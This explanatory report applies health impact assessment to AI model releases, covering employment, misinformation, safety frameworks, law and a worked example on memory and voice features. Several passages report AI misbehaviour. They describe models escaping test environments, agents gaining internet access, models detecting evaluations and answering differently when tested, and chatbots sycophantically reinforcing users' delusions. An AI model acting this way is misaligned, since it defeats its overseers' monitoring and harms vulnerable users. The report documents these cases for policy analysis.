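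Yet deaths can fall when unemployment rises. In *Lives versus Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025) compared parts of the United States that the 2007–2009 recession hit to different degrees. They estimated that a 4.6-percentage-point rise in unemployment, as in that recession, lowered the annual death rate by 2.3% for at least ten years. About three quarters of the avoided deaths were among people aged 65 and over, few of whom had lost income when the local job market shrank. Cleaner air could explain between a fifth and all of the fall in deaths.

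These findings are compatible with the Pennsylvania study, because a man who loses his job may die earlier while his retired neighbours breathe cleaner air. But an assessor should not count on cleaner air when AI causes the job losses, because AI could reduce employment without reducing production, and data centres add to air pollution.

### Whether AI is reducing employment

The evidence for the first step, from AI to job loss, is more recent and less settled. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But in occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Employers had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

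The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology firms or controlled for exposure to rising interest rates. It shrank when they controlled for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. They describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) also found that unemployment rose more in exposed occupations because people took longer to find work. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new US graduates in summer 2026. Both results could be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is not counted as unemployed.

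Totals for the whole economy are harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 construction jobs building data centres. An HIA should not simply subtract one figure from the other, because few laid-off office workers are likely to get the construction jobs.

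The strongest study of job loss and mortality looked at men who lost jobs they had held for years, but the clearest sign of AI's effect on employment is among young people whom employers never hired. An assessor therefore has no good reason to apply a 50% to 100% rise in deaths to a 23-year-old who spends a few more months looking for work. Lower earnings over a whole career might shorten that person's life, but it would take decades to find out.

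### A recession caused by AI

In *Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health* (*Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, 2025), Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues suggest that AI could also harm people by causing a lasting recession. The risk would depend on the ratio of AI capital to labour, which rises as firms replace workers with AI. A small rise would increase workers' productivity and reduce prices, so people would buy more and firms would hire. Beyond some threshold, displaced professionals would compete for lower-paid work and push wages down. Households would then spend less, and firms would cut more jobs, even in industries that AI had not directly affected.

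The article links these losses to financial hardship, isolation, family conflict and "deaths of despair", but does not estimate how many people would fall ill or die. It also has no simulation of its own. It cites one by many of the same researchers, Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2024), in *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, which uses Australian data and runs to mid-2050. In the baseline, the ratio of capital to labour grows by 1.8% a year, its average since 1995. The table gives the median differences from that baseline if AI makes the ratio grow faster:

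| Yearly growth in the ratio | People unemployed or underemployed | Disposable income per person | What people can afford to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +37% | −13% | −8% |
| 7% | +98% | −26% | −21% |
| 10% | +137% | −32% | −28% |

The figures in the last column fall by less than income because they include the effect of AI making some goods cheaper. In the mildest scenario, the 95% interval for that column runs from a 15% fall to a very slight rise.

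The model assumes that governments do not intervene, that the share of the population in the labour force stays constant, and that unemployment pushes wages down. If the ratio grew by 11% a year, which the researchers equate with AI replacing a quarter of current work, new jobs would have to appear 10.8 times as fast as now to stop consumption falling below the baseline over 20 years. If the ratio grew more slowly, a smaller increase would be enough. The new jobs could come from new industries or government programmes.

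The simulation is weak evidence that such a recession will happen. The researchers chose the growth rates themselves, so the results cannot show how fast firms will adopt AI. In the equations they describe, lower consumption does not lead firms to cut more jobs, although the theory depends on that loop. The intervals reflect uncertainty about four inputs but not the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

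Many economists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as they have before. In Australia, the share of people in non-routine cognitive jobs, such as managers and professionals, rose by 12 percentage points between 1986 and 2022 while routine work declined. Occhipinti and colleagues reply that generative AI can do much of this non-routine work too, including work in jobs that do not exist yet. Their argument has become more plausible as models have improved since GPT-4, their main example, but the payroll data do not yet show losses across the economy.

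### From AI-written text to illness

Suppose somebody uses a model to write a false claim about the measles vaccine. A parent sees it on social media, believes it and decides not to vaccinate their child, who then catches measles. Researchers have mostly studied the early steps of this pathway.

Parikh and colleagues summarise several experiments. In some, AI-written health misinformation was indistinguishable from human-written text. In others, AI-written policy arguments changed attitudes as effectively as human ones, and people who wrote with a biased model shifted their own views. These experiments measured short-term responses to a single task, often with models that developers have since replaced. Parikh and colleagues compare this with studying diet by serving one meal in a laboratory. They say it is still unknown how long-term reliance on AI health advice affects people's use of care.

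A change in attitude may not change behaviour. A doubtful parent may still have a child vaccinated because the school requires it, and one who trusts the vaccine may never book an appointment. Suppose a million parents saw the false claim and 1% of them, or 10,000, became more doubtful. If one in 20 of those parents then refused the vaccine, 500 children would miss it, but if only one in 200 refused, 50 would. The team could estimate the 1% from an attitude experiment, but it would need vaccination records to estimate the share who refuse. To estimate the resulting measles cases, it would also need to know how much of the virus was circulating and how many other children were immune.

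The finding that AI persuades as well as people do also implies that readers would be no worse off if a campaign replaced its human writers with a model and published the same amount. The harm would have to come from AI making false claims cheaper to produce, easier to tailor or more widespread. An assessor would therefore need to know what people saw, which social media companies are best placed to measure. The assessor should also count the benefits, because health services can use the same models to write clear and persuasive advice in favour of vaccination.

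### How much one release adds

Even if researchers could measure every step, they would still have to divide the effect between models. Suppose five developers sell similar models for customer service, each with a fifth of the market, and together the models displace 50,000 workers. If one developer withdrew its model, 90% of its customers would switch to a rival, so 9,000 of the 10,000 jobs associated with that model would disappear anyway.

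| How the assessor attributes the losses | Jobs lost per developer | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a world without that one model | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Divide all losses by market share | 10,000 | 50,000 |

For a decision about one release, the right comparison is with what would happen without that one model. But if all five developers used this comparison, their assessments together would account for only a tenth of the losses, and each could reasonably conclude that its own model hardly mattered. Dividing the losses by market share gives the correct total but overstates what any single developer could prevent. That method would be more useful for sharing costs, for example through an insurance fund for displaced workers. The 2024 paper by Occhipinti and colleagues mentions such a fund, though the companies that automate jobs would pay into it.

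How many job losses can be traced to one model depends heavily on how many customers would switch to a rival without it. If no rival could do what the model does, withdrawing it might save nearly all 10,000 jobs. But if a rival caught up six months later, the release would only have brought the losses forward by six months. A release might also push competitors to launch sooner, in which case a comparison that assumed their plans stayed the same would understate its effect.

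Misinformation is similarly hard to trace to one model, since a propagandist whom one model refuses can try another. The effects of differences between models are easier to trace. If a new model repeats a vaccine myth to people who ask an innocent question and competing models do not, the error can be traced to that model, and its developer can find and fix it before release.

### Who should assess the combined effect

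Environmental assessors have faced this problem for decades. They use cumulative assessment, which adds a project's effects to those of other existing and planned projects, because one factory's waste may do little harm to a river that ten factories together would poison. The NAACP wanted something similar at Southaven when it complained that the permit for xAI's 41 turbines did not account for those already running. Strategic environmental assessment applies the idea earlier, to a whole plan or programme, such as a national energy plan. A 2001 European Union directive requires strategic assessments for many public plans, and these include cumulative effects.

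A labour ministry could assess the automation of customer service as a whole, whichever AI models employers use. It could compare fast adoption with slow adoption without tracing each job loss to a developer. Public Health Wales similarly assessed Brexit as a whole instead of each new trade rule.

The analogy with an energy plan is imperfect because a government adopts an energy plan and can amend it, but nobody adopts a plan for AI releases. A cumulative assessment would need to go to somebody able to act on it, probably a public body. Such a body could also require competitors to provide data they would not share with each other, and could link those data to employment and death records.

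Governments also control some of the later steps in the pathway. Losing a job probably does less damage where people keep their health insurance and a reasonable income. Occhipinti and colleagues recommend that countries with employment-based insurance extend public cover, and that governments monitor job displacement and use simulations to find each country's threshold. Monitoring is more practical than trying to find a threshold, because nobody has established that one exists.

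Developers should still report to the public body which tasks their customers are automating and how a new model changes that, because only they can see this in detail. They should also assess the effects that they can alter through design. Asking each developer to forecast national unemployment or vaccination rates would produce several incompatible estimates, each based on partial data and written by a company with an interest in the answer.

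## What do current reviews of frontier models cover and miss?

Developers review frontier models before release, mainly to find out whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Since late 2025 they have also tested more systematically how models reply to people in distress. These tests grade the replies but do not estimate their effects on users' health.

### Capability thresholds

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that names the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal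 Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

Reaching a threshold does not stop a release. OpenAI rated a model, Astra, Critical for the first time in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November with a Critical rating for cybersecurity and High ratings for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

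A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control over a model. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

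An HIA team would use a different counterfactual, comparing a model released in December 2026 with the models people can already use. But the fixed baseline has the advantage that no developer can excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's is just as bad. The usual HIA comparison allows that excuse, as the example of five developers sharing 50,000 job losses showed.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly. It sets "critical capability levels" for risks including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and its 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation. Anthropic also tests for biological threats and for risks from autonomous models, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

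### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the checks:

- During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape from their isolated computing environments.
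- Before employees use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, examines alerts from employees' use and has outsiders test its most capable models.

These reviews have changed decisions. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. HIA evaluators would call a postponed release direct effectiveness, although this is the company's own account. The reviews also use a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

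OpenAI wants to move towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", but says AI will be hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants because new behaviour emerges as capabilities grow. A safety case would give an outsider a chain of reasoning to check, much as a pathway diagram does in an HIA.

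OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four external organisations, including the evaluators METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. The arrangements include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a way to settle disputes, which help with the independence problem that weakened the oil pipeline review in Chad. But the assessors will study alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they will consider users' health only where a safeguard concerns it.

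Other companies do less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and Anthropic first overall, but gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

### Which health effects developers test

Developers publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. By the time of GPT-5.1, in late 2025, OpenAI had added two health topics to its standard pre-release tests: unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. In August 2026 OpenAI reported its first dedicated tests for users under 18.

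OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on HealthBench, which grades replies to health questions, and on simulated users in mental distress. In October, OpenAI added MentalHealthBench, which covers a wider range of everyday problems, to the tests in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Anthropic tests replies about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating.

| Health effect | What developers test | What an HIA would also need |
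|---|---|---|
| Suicide, self-harm, psychosis | Replies in difficult or simulated conversations | How many users get better or worse |
| Medical advice | Replies to health questions | What users do next, and what they would have done without the model |
| Emotional dependence | Replies that might encourage it | Changes in loneliness and time with other people |
| Mass poisoning or infection | Ability to help someone make a weapon | The chance that someone uses it |
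| Job loss and air pollution | Outside the four risks in OpenAI's governance framework | Almost everything |

The GPT-6 Astra card has about two pages on health and about 50 on alignment and whether people can monitor the model. The difference gives a fair idea of the company's priorities, although page counts are a poor measure of effort.

The results can also be hard to use. In OpenAI's tests, the voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96 on self-harm, up from 0.89 for the previous voice model, but 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88 (higher scores are better). These scores do not show whether the new model is better for users' health overall, because that depends on how many users each problem affects and how much harm a bad reply does. They also do not apply to ordinary conversations, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing voice models handled badly.

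OpenAI distinguishes its tests before release from its measurements after release. The tests use long conversations close to a "worst case", often with bad replies from older models already inserted. The measurements show how common problems are among real users. An assessor needs these measurements to estimate a burden, but a company can only make them for a new model once people are using it.

Anthropic's system cards show how the company responded when a health test went badly. When it released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the models had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with this on its own website, claude.ai, by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and was still working on a fix in training. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found that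 the website's prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

A firm that builds a companion app on the same model writes its own prompt, so its users may not get that protection. An HIA would list those users as a separate group. However, the protection on developers' own sites may be limited. Transluce compared chatbot apps with the programming interfaces behind them and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that pointed to sources of help.

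Models may also detect that they are being tested. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did, and expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model replies more carefully when it detects signs that a suicidal user is simulated, its score will overstate how well it responds to real ones.

### State laws and the 50-death threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York and Illinois have followed. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026),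 Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

These laws focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's governance framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose a chatbot with 1.2 billion users contributed to one extra suicide a year per million users. That would be 1,200 deaths a year, but each would be a separate incident, so none would meet the 50-death threshold. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework would probably miss these deaths too.

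Authorities have begun to act on other failures. EconoTimes reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from testing environments. The attorney general is asking a court to order safeguards.

### Public health in the EU AI Act

European law defines risk more broadly. Under the EU AI Act, systemic risk depends partly on a model's actual or foreseeable "negative effects on public health", safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm does not have to come from a single incident, so a model that slightly worsened depression across Europe could arguably fit the definition if the risk came from its advanced capabilities and could spread at scale.

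The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists public health among the types of risk to consider and gives public mental health as an example. But the four risks that every signatory must assess are the same four that OpenAI's governance framework covers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but the code leaves much of that to their own judgement.

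OpenAI's framework publicly summarizes how the company follows the code. In it, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release often works better against manipulation than testing beforehand. The framework has no separate categories for depression and loneliness.

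The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. A regulator that wanted developers to pay more attention to health could ask a developer to explain why it had left out mental health, and would not need a new definition to do so.

### Who could block a release

The US Congress is considering three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they differ in how the regulator would act:

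| Proposal | Government's power over a release | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Must approve an advanced model before release | Approval is the default requirement |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Can block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions |

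None of these is law. The MONITOR Act comes closest to the permits that gave Thai courts power over industrial projects, because a developer would have to wait for the regulator's decision. The regulator's mandate would matter as much as its power, because a regulator told to look for dangerous models may have no reason to study a chatbot's effect on loneliness.

OpenAI supports mandatory national rules based on capabilities. It also backs several California bills, including one to protect young people and another on independent safety assessments. Rules based only on capabilities would leave out much of what an HIA covers, since a model without dangerous capabilities could still give millions of people slightly worse health advice.

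### Algorithmic impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of how an AI system may affect people, usually for one stated use. It resembles HIA more than a capability test does, because the assessor starts with a decision and the people it will affect.

In Canada, federal departments complete an online questionnaire before they automate an administrative decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The questions cover effects on health and well-being as well as rights, income and the environment. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels require more safeguards, such as outside review and a human decision-maker. Strong mitigation can reduce the score by 15%. A questionnaire is inexpensive and consistent, but a total score can hide a severe effect on one group, as North Tyneside's net score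 could.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed a more participatory process in *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022). The process was for companies and researchers seeking access to a planned national collection of medical images. Applicants would write down possible harms and benefits, then discuss them with patients and members of the public at a workshop. A committee would use the finished assessment when deciding whether to grant access, so a poor assessment could lead to refusal. The NHS announced a trial of the process in 2022.

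The EU AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, who may be affected, what could go wrong and what they will do about it. The duty falls on the organisation using the system, which knows the setting better than the developer does. The EU has postponed this duty, along with its other rules for high-risk systems, until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

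ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives organisations voluntary guidance on when and how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society. It does not oblige a company that follows it to change a release, whatever the assessment finds.

Bias audits, a related kind of review, suggest that a legal duty to publish can be easy to avoid. New York City requires employers to publish these audits for some automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers decide whether their own tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

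### Proposals closest to HIA

In March 2026, WHO reported that an expert workshop had called for impact assessments of AI to include mental health. Existing procedures could accommodate this, but a single question on a long form would satisfy the recommendation and provide little information.

In *AI and Mental Health*, Baber, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose a mental health impact assessment for every AI-related policy in the United Kingdom. The commentary covers job loss and insecurity as well as harmful chatbot replies, so its scope reflects the wider view of health that HIA requires. They also want a strong national public health body, because the government abolished Public Health England in 2021 and no comparable organisation speaks for public health on AI.

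Their proposal has a gap, because an assessment limited to AI policies would miss other policies that affect the use of AI. They argue, for example, that new employment rights, a higher minimum wage and higher payroll charges could together encourage British firms to replace staff with AI. A company's decision to release a model is not a government policy, so assessing it would need a separate duty.

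### Rare catastrophes and expected burden

HIA is also limited by missing data. Researchers have the data to estimate the expected burden of air pollution, which is the chance of an effect multiplied by its size, but nobody has comparable data on pandemics started with help from AI.

Suppose such a pandemic would kill 10 million people, and experts put the chance of a particular release causing one between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths is between 1 and 1,000. The release would look less harmful than a year of xAI's temporary turbines at Southaven at the low end of that range, and worse than a year of pollution from every data centre in the United States at the high end.

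Averaging does not solve the problem. If an assessor gave equal weight to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 expected deaths, the average would be about 278, and 90% of it would come from the highest figure. The average would depend mostly on the assessor's guess about the highest plausible probability, and a different expert could easily choose one ten times higher or lower.

A capability threshold avoids this calculation, because a reviewer can test whether a model helps novices plan the steps towards a weapon without knowing how many people would try. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This precaution is sensible when a mistake could kill millions, but applying it to every minor effect would make almost any release impossible to approve.

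Even with thresholds, somebody has to judge how probable harm is when deciding whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI says it considers both the scale and the probability of harm in that decision. But its published tiers describe what a model can do, so outsiders cannot see what level of risk the company accepted.

Reviewers can still use expected burden to calculate how likely a harm must be to outweigh the benefits of release. If delaying the release would lead to an estimated 100 deaths through worse medical advice, the expected deaths from a pandemic that would kill 10 million people would exceed that number at any probability above 1 in 100,000. Reviewers could then discuss whether the safeguards make them confident that the probability is below that threshold, which is easier than agreeing on a single figure.

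### Testing a model apart from its uses

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, doubt that testing a general-purpose model on its own can reveal most of its harms. A program that screens job applicants has one task, so an evaluator knows what to measure, which inputs to expect and what counts as a right answer. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, legal documents or software, each with different risks. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, but the results may predict little about how the model performs in a clinic or a school.

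The harm also depends on how other firms later adapt and instruct the model, who they let use it and whether they have a person check its work. Wang and colleagues call the failure to consider this setting the "framing trap". They criticise SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, for this reason. The bill would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, and such an assessment could miss harm that arises from the setting.

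Wang and colleagues have similar objections to laws that select models by the amount of computing used in training. A compute threshold can exempt a small misinformation bot and cover a harmless climate model. Companies may also redesign their products to avoid it. When Europe regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, some seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be no safer. Wang and colleagues would usually regulate uses and their consequences instead.

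Anthropic's experience with suicide and self-harm supports part of this argument, since changing the instructions on one website largely dealt with a problem in the underlying model. But Transluce found that newer models reinforced delusions far less often than older ones, while moving from a programming interface to an app made little difference. The choice of model clearly matters for replies to people in crisis, and the developer can measure its effect before release.

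Wang and colleagues also accept model-level rules as a last resort, if regulating uses would be impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. Help with biological weapons is a good candidate for such a rule, because punishing the user afterwards would be too late. The case is even stronger for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them.

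## How would a health impact assessment of a model release work?

Suppose a company runs a general assistant with 400 million weekly users and plans to add two features in three months' time: a memory that lasts between conversations, and a more expressive voice that can laugh, pause and change tone. The company, its users, and the ratings, stage sizes, stopping rules and decision record below are hypothetical, but the studies are real. Companies have tried gradual rollouts, settings for teenagers and research with outsiders, but no developer appears to have combined them in an HIA of a release.

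### Screening

A team of two or three people could screen the release in a day, using the same questions as for the rural bus service.

- **How many people would it affect?** Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for help with their mental health. Among users in severe distress, the share was almost half. If this assistant's users are similar, more than 100 million of them bring it their problems.
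- **How severe could the effects be?** Most would be mild and reversible, but a psychotic episode or a suicide would not be.
- **Who is most vulnerable?** The team lists teenagers, isolated people, and people who have had psychosis or mania.
- **Is the decision still open?** The company has finished training the model, but it can still cheaply change the default settings, age limits and pace of the launch.
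- **Would an assessment add anything?** The company already grades the model's replies. Those grades do not show whether people become more or less depressed after months with an assistant that remembers them.

The answers justify a full assessment. A faster spell-checker would probably have failed the first two questions, and the team could have stopped there.

### Scoping

The team drops two effects. Voice uses more computing power, so the team asks for an estimate of the extra electricity and passes it to whoever reviews the data centres. It leaves job losses to a public body that can assess all developers together. The team keeps seven pathways, three of them benefits:

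| Pathway | Groups | Evidence | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer voice → more time and closeness → change in depression (either direction) | All voice users | Randomised trials lasting four weeks | Calculated range | Moderate for one month, low after that |
| Memory stores a delusion → assistant agrees with it → illness gets worse | People with psychosis or mania | Tests of replies, chat logs, a survey | Rating in words | Low |
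| Warmer voice → emotional dependence → less time for other people | Heavy users, teenagers | One large trial of warmer language | Measure during staged release | Moderate for attachment, low for health |
| Advice from the assistant replaces advice from friends → less support | People with few close contacts | One five-day trial | Measure during staged release | Low |
| Memory recalls medicines and allergies → safer health advice (benefit) | People with long-term illness | No direct trial | Test replies with and without memory | Low |
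| Voice makes the assistant easier to use → better access to information (benefit) | People who cannot easily read or type | Users' own accounts | Workshop with those users | High that it helps, low on how much |
| Support when nobody else is available → fewer symptoms (benefit) | People without access to care | One feasibility trial | Measure during staged release | Low |

The counterfactual is the existing assistant, and the team should leave out users who would otherwise switch to a rival that already offers the new features.

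### What trials of memory and voice have found

The best evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied whether each person's chatbot could access earlier conversations, whether the conversations covered emotional topics or politics, and how relationship-seeking the model's behavior was. They set the last of these by adjusting the model's internal calculations, which let them raise or lower its warmth in even steps.

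Neither memory nor warmth had a detectable effect on emotional or social health, but warmth increased attachment. People who used warmer models felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment was highest with moderately warm models and lower with even warmer ones. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to the warmth that produced the most attachment, so making a current assistant slightly warmer could bring it close to that level.

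Kirk and colleagues also found a pattern in which people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would show it for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one. If 60 million people used the new voice, it would be wrong for the team to divide by 23 and report 2.6 million new cases of dependency, because the trial compared much larger differences in warmth than the company plans, and the pattern is not a diagnosis. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

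*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested how a chatbot's memory affects its users. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from a model with or without memory. Memory did not make them feel closer to the model or accept more of its impossible suggestions. People became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice whether or not their model had memory, which suggests that repeated use of the chatbot is a likelier cause than memory.

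In both trials, memory had little effect on most of what the researchers measured. But tests of models' replies suggest that memory can make models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user at the expense of being right. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that three memory systems made models more sycophantic than giving them the earlier chat did, and *PersistBench* (2026) found that switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy. These findings are compatible with the trials, because sycophancy may have little effect on most people and still be dangerous for someone with a delusion.

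### A range that includes zero

The team calculates the effect of the warmer voice on depression. The closest available figure is the difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 worse to 0.05 better.

To turn this into people, the team needs to know how many users already have at least moderate depressive symptoms. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), 195 of 766 participants (25%) scored above the usual cut-off. If scores follow a normal distribution and the voice shifts everyone's by the same amount, the results for 60 million voice users are:

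| Change in emotional health | Share with at least moderate symptoms | Change in number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 standard deviations worse | 26.6% | 970,000 more |
| None | 25.0% | 0 |
| 0.05 standard deviations better | 23.4% | 940,000 fewer |

The estimate therefore ranges from about 940,000 fewer people with these symptoms to 970,000 more, with zero near the middle. "No effect" would be a fair summary of the trial, but it would hide how much a tiny effect could matter at this scale.

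The range depends on several assumptions. The planned change in warmth is smaller than the one in the trial, which should narrow the range, but people will use the voice for longer than four weeks, which could widen it. The trial changed the model's language, and a change in voice may have different effects. The measure of emotional health also combined depression with anxiety and general well-being.

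The emulated trial by Perlis and colleagues is less suitable here because it compared frequent AI users with everyone else, and the users in this assessment already have the assistant. Its interval is also nearly three times as wide when converted to the same scale.

Making a confidence interval ten times narrower takes about 100 times as many participants, so a trial of roughly 200,000 people could cut the range to about 100,000 either way. No university could easily recruit that many people, but the company could do it during a staged release.

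### A rating in words

The team has no formula for the pathway from the assistant's memory to users' delusions. Suppose a man tells the assistant that his neighbours are spying on him. The assistant stores this as a fact about his life and a week later suggests ways to avoid being watched. Without memory, he would have had to raise the belief again, and the assistant would have had another chance to question it.

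Parts of this have happened. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of delusional users' chat logs, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced the users' beliefs, though such logs cannot show how common the problem is. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* surveyed 952 people. Those who used AI several times a day scored 21.8 on a measure of distress from psychosis-like experiences, compared with 12.7 for less frequent users. People who had never used AI scored about the same as users overall. As in the US survey of AI use and depression, it is unclear whether heavy use or distress came first.

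With 400 million users, it is almost certain that at least one person would be harmed, so the team needs a more demanding definition. It decides that "probable" will mean a better than even chance of at least 100 extra hospital admissions a year, and "possible" will mean that this is plausible but the evidence is too thin to put the chance above even. The rating then reads:

- **Direction:** harm
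- **Likelihood:** possible
- **Severity:** high, because an episode can lead to a hospital stay or suicide
- **Who bears it:** people with present or past psychosis or mania, especially if they use the assistant heavily
- **Evidence:** good that models can reinforce delusions, weak on how often memory would make someone ill

A "possible" harm would not normally stop a launch, but it is enough to justify a precaution that takes little effort, such as preventing the assistant from treating a stored belief as an established fact.

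### Recommendations and the decision record

Some obvious recommendations have weak support, such as making a neutral voice the default. Fang and colleagues found that heavy users of a neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text, so the team recommends keeping the present voice as the default and testing the expressive one as an option.

The team has better evidence for its advice on memory, which is to leave it off until a user turns it on and to have the assistant ask before storing anything about health. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. The AI had initiated most of these entries itself, often with psychological or personal details, so users may not know what an assistant has stored about them.

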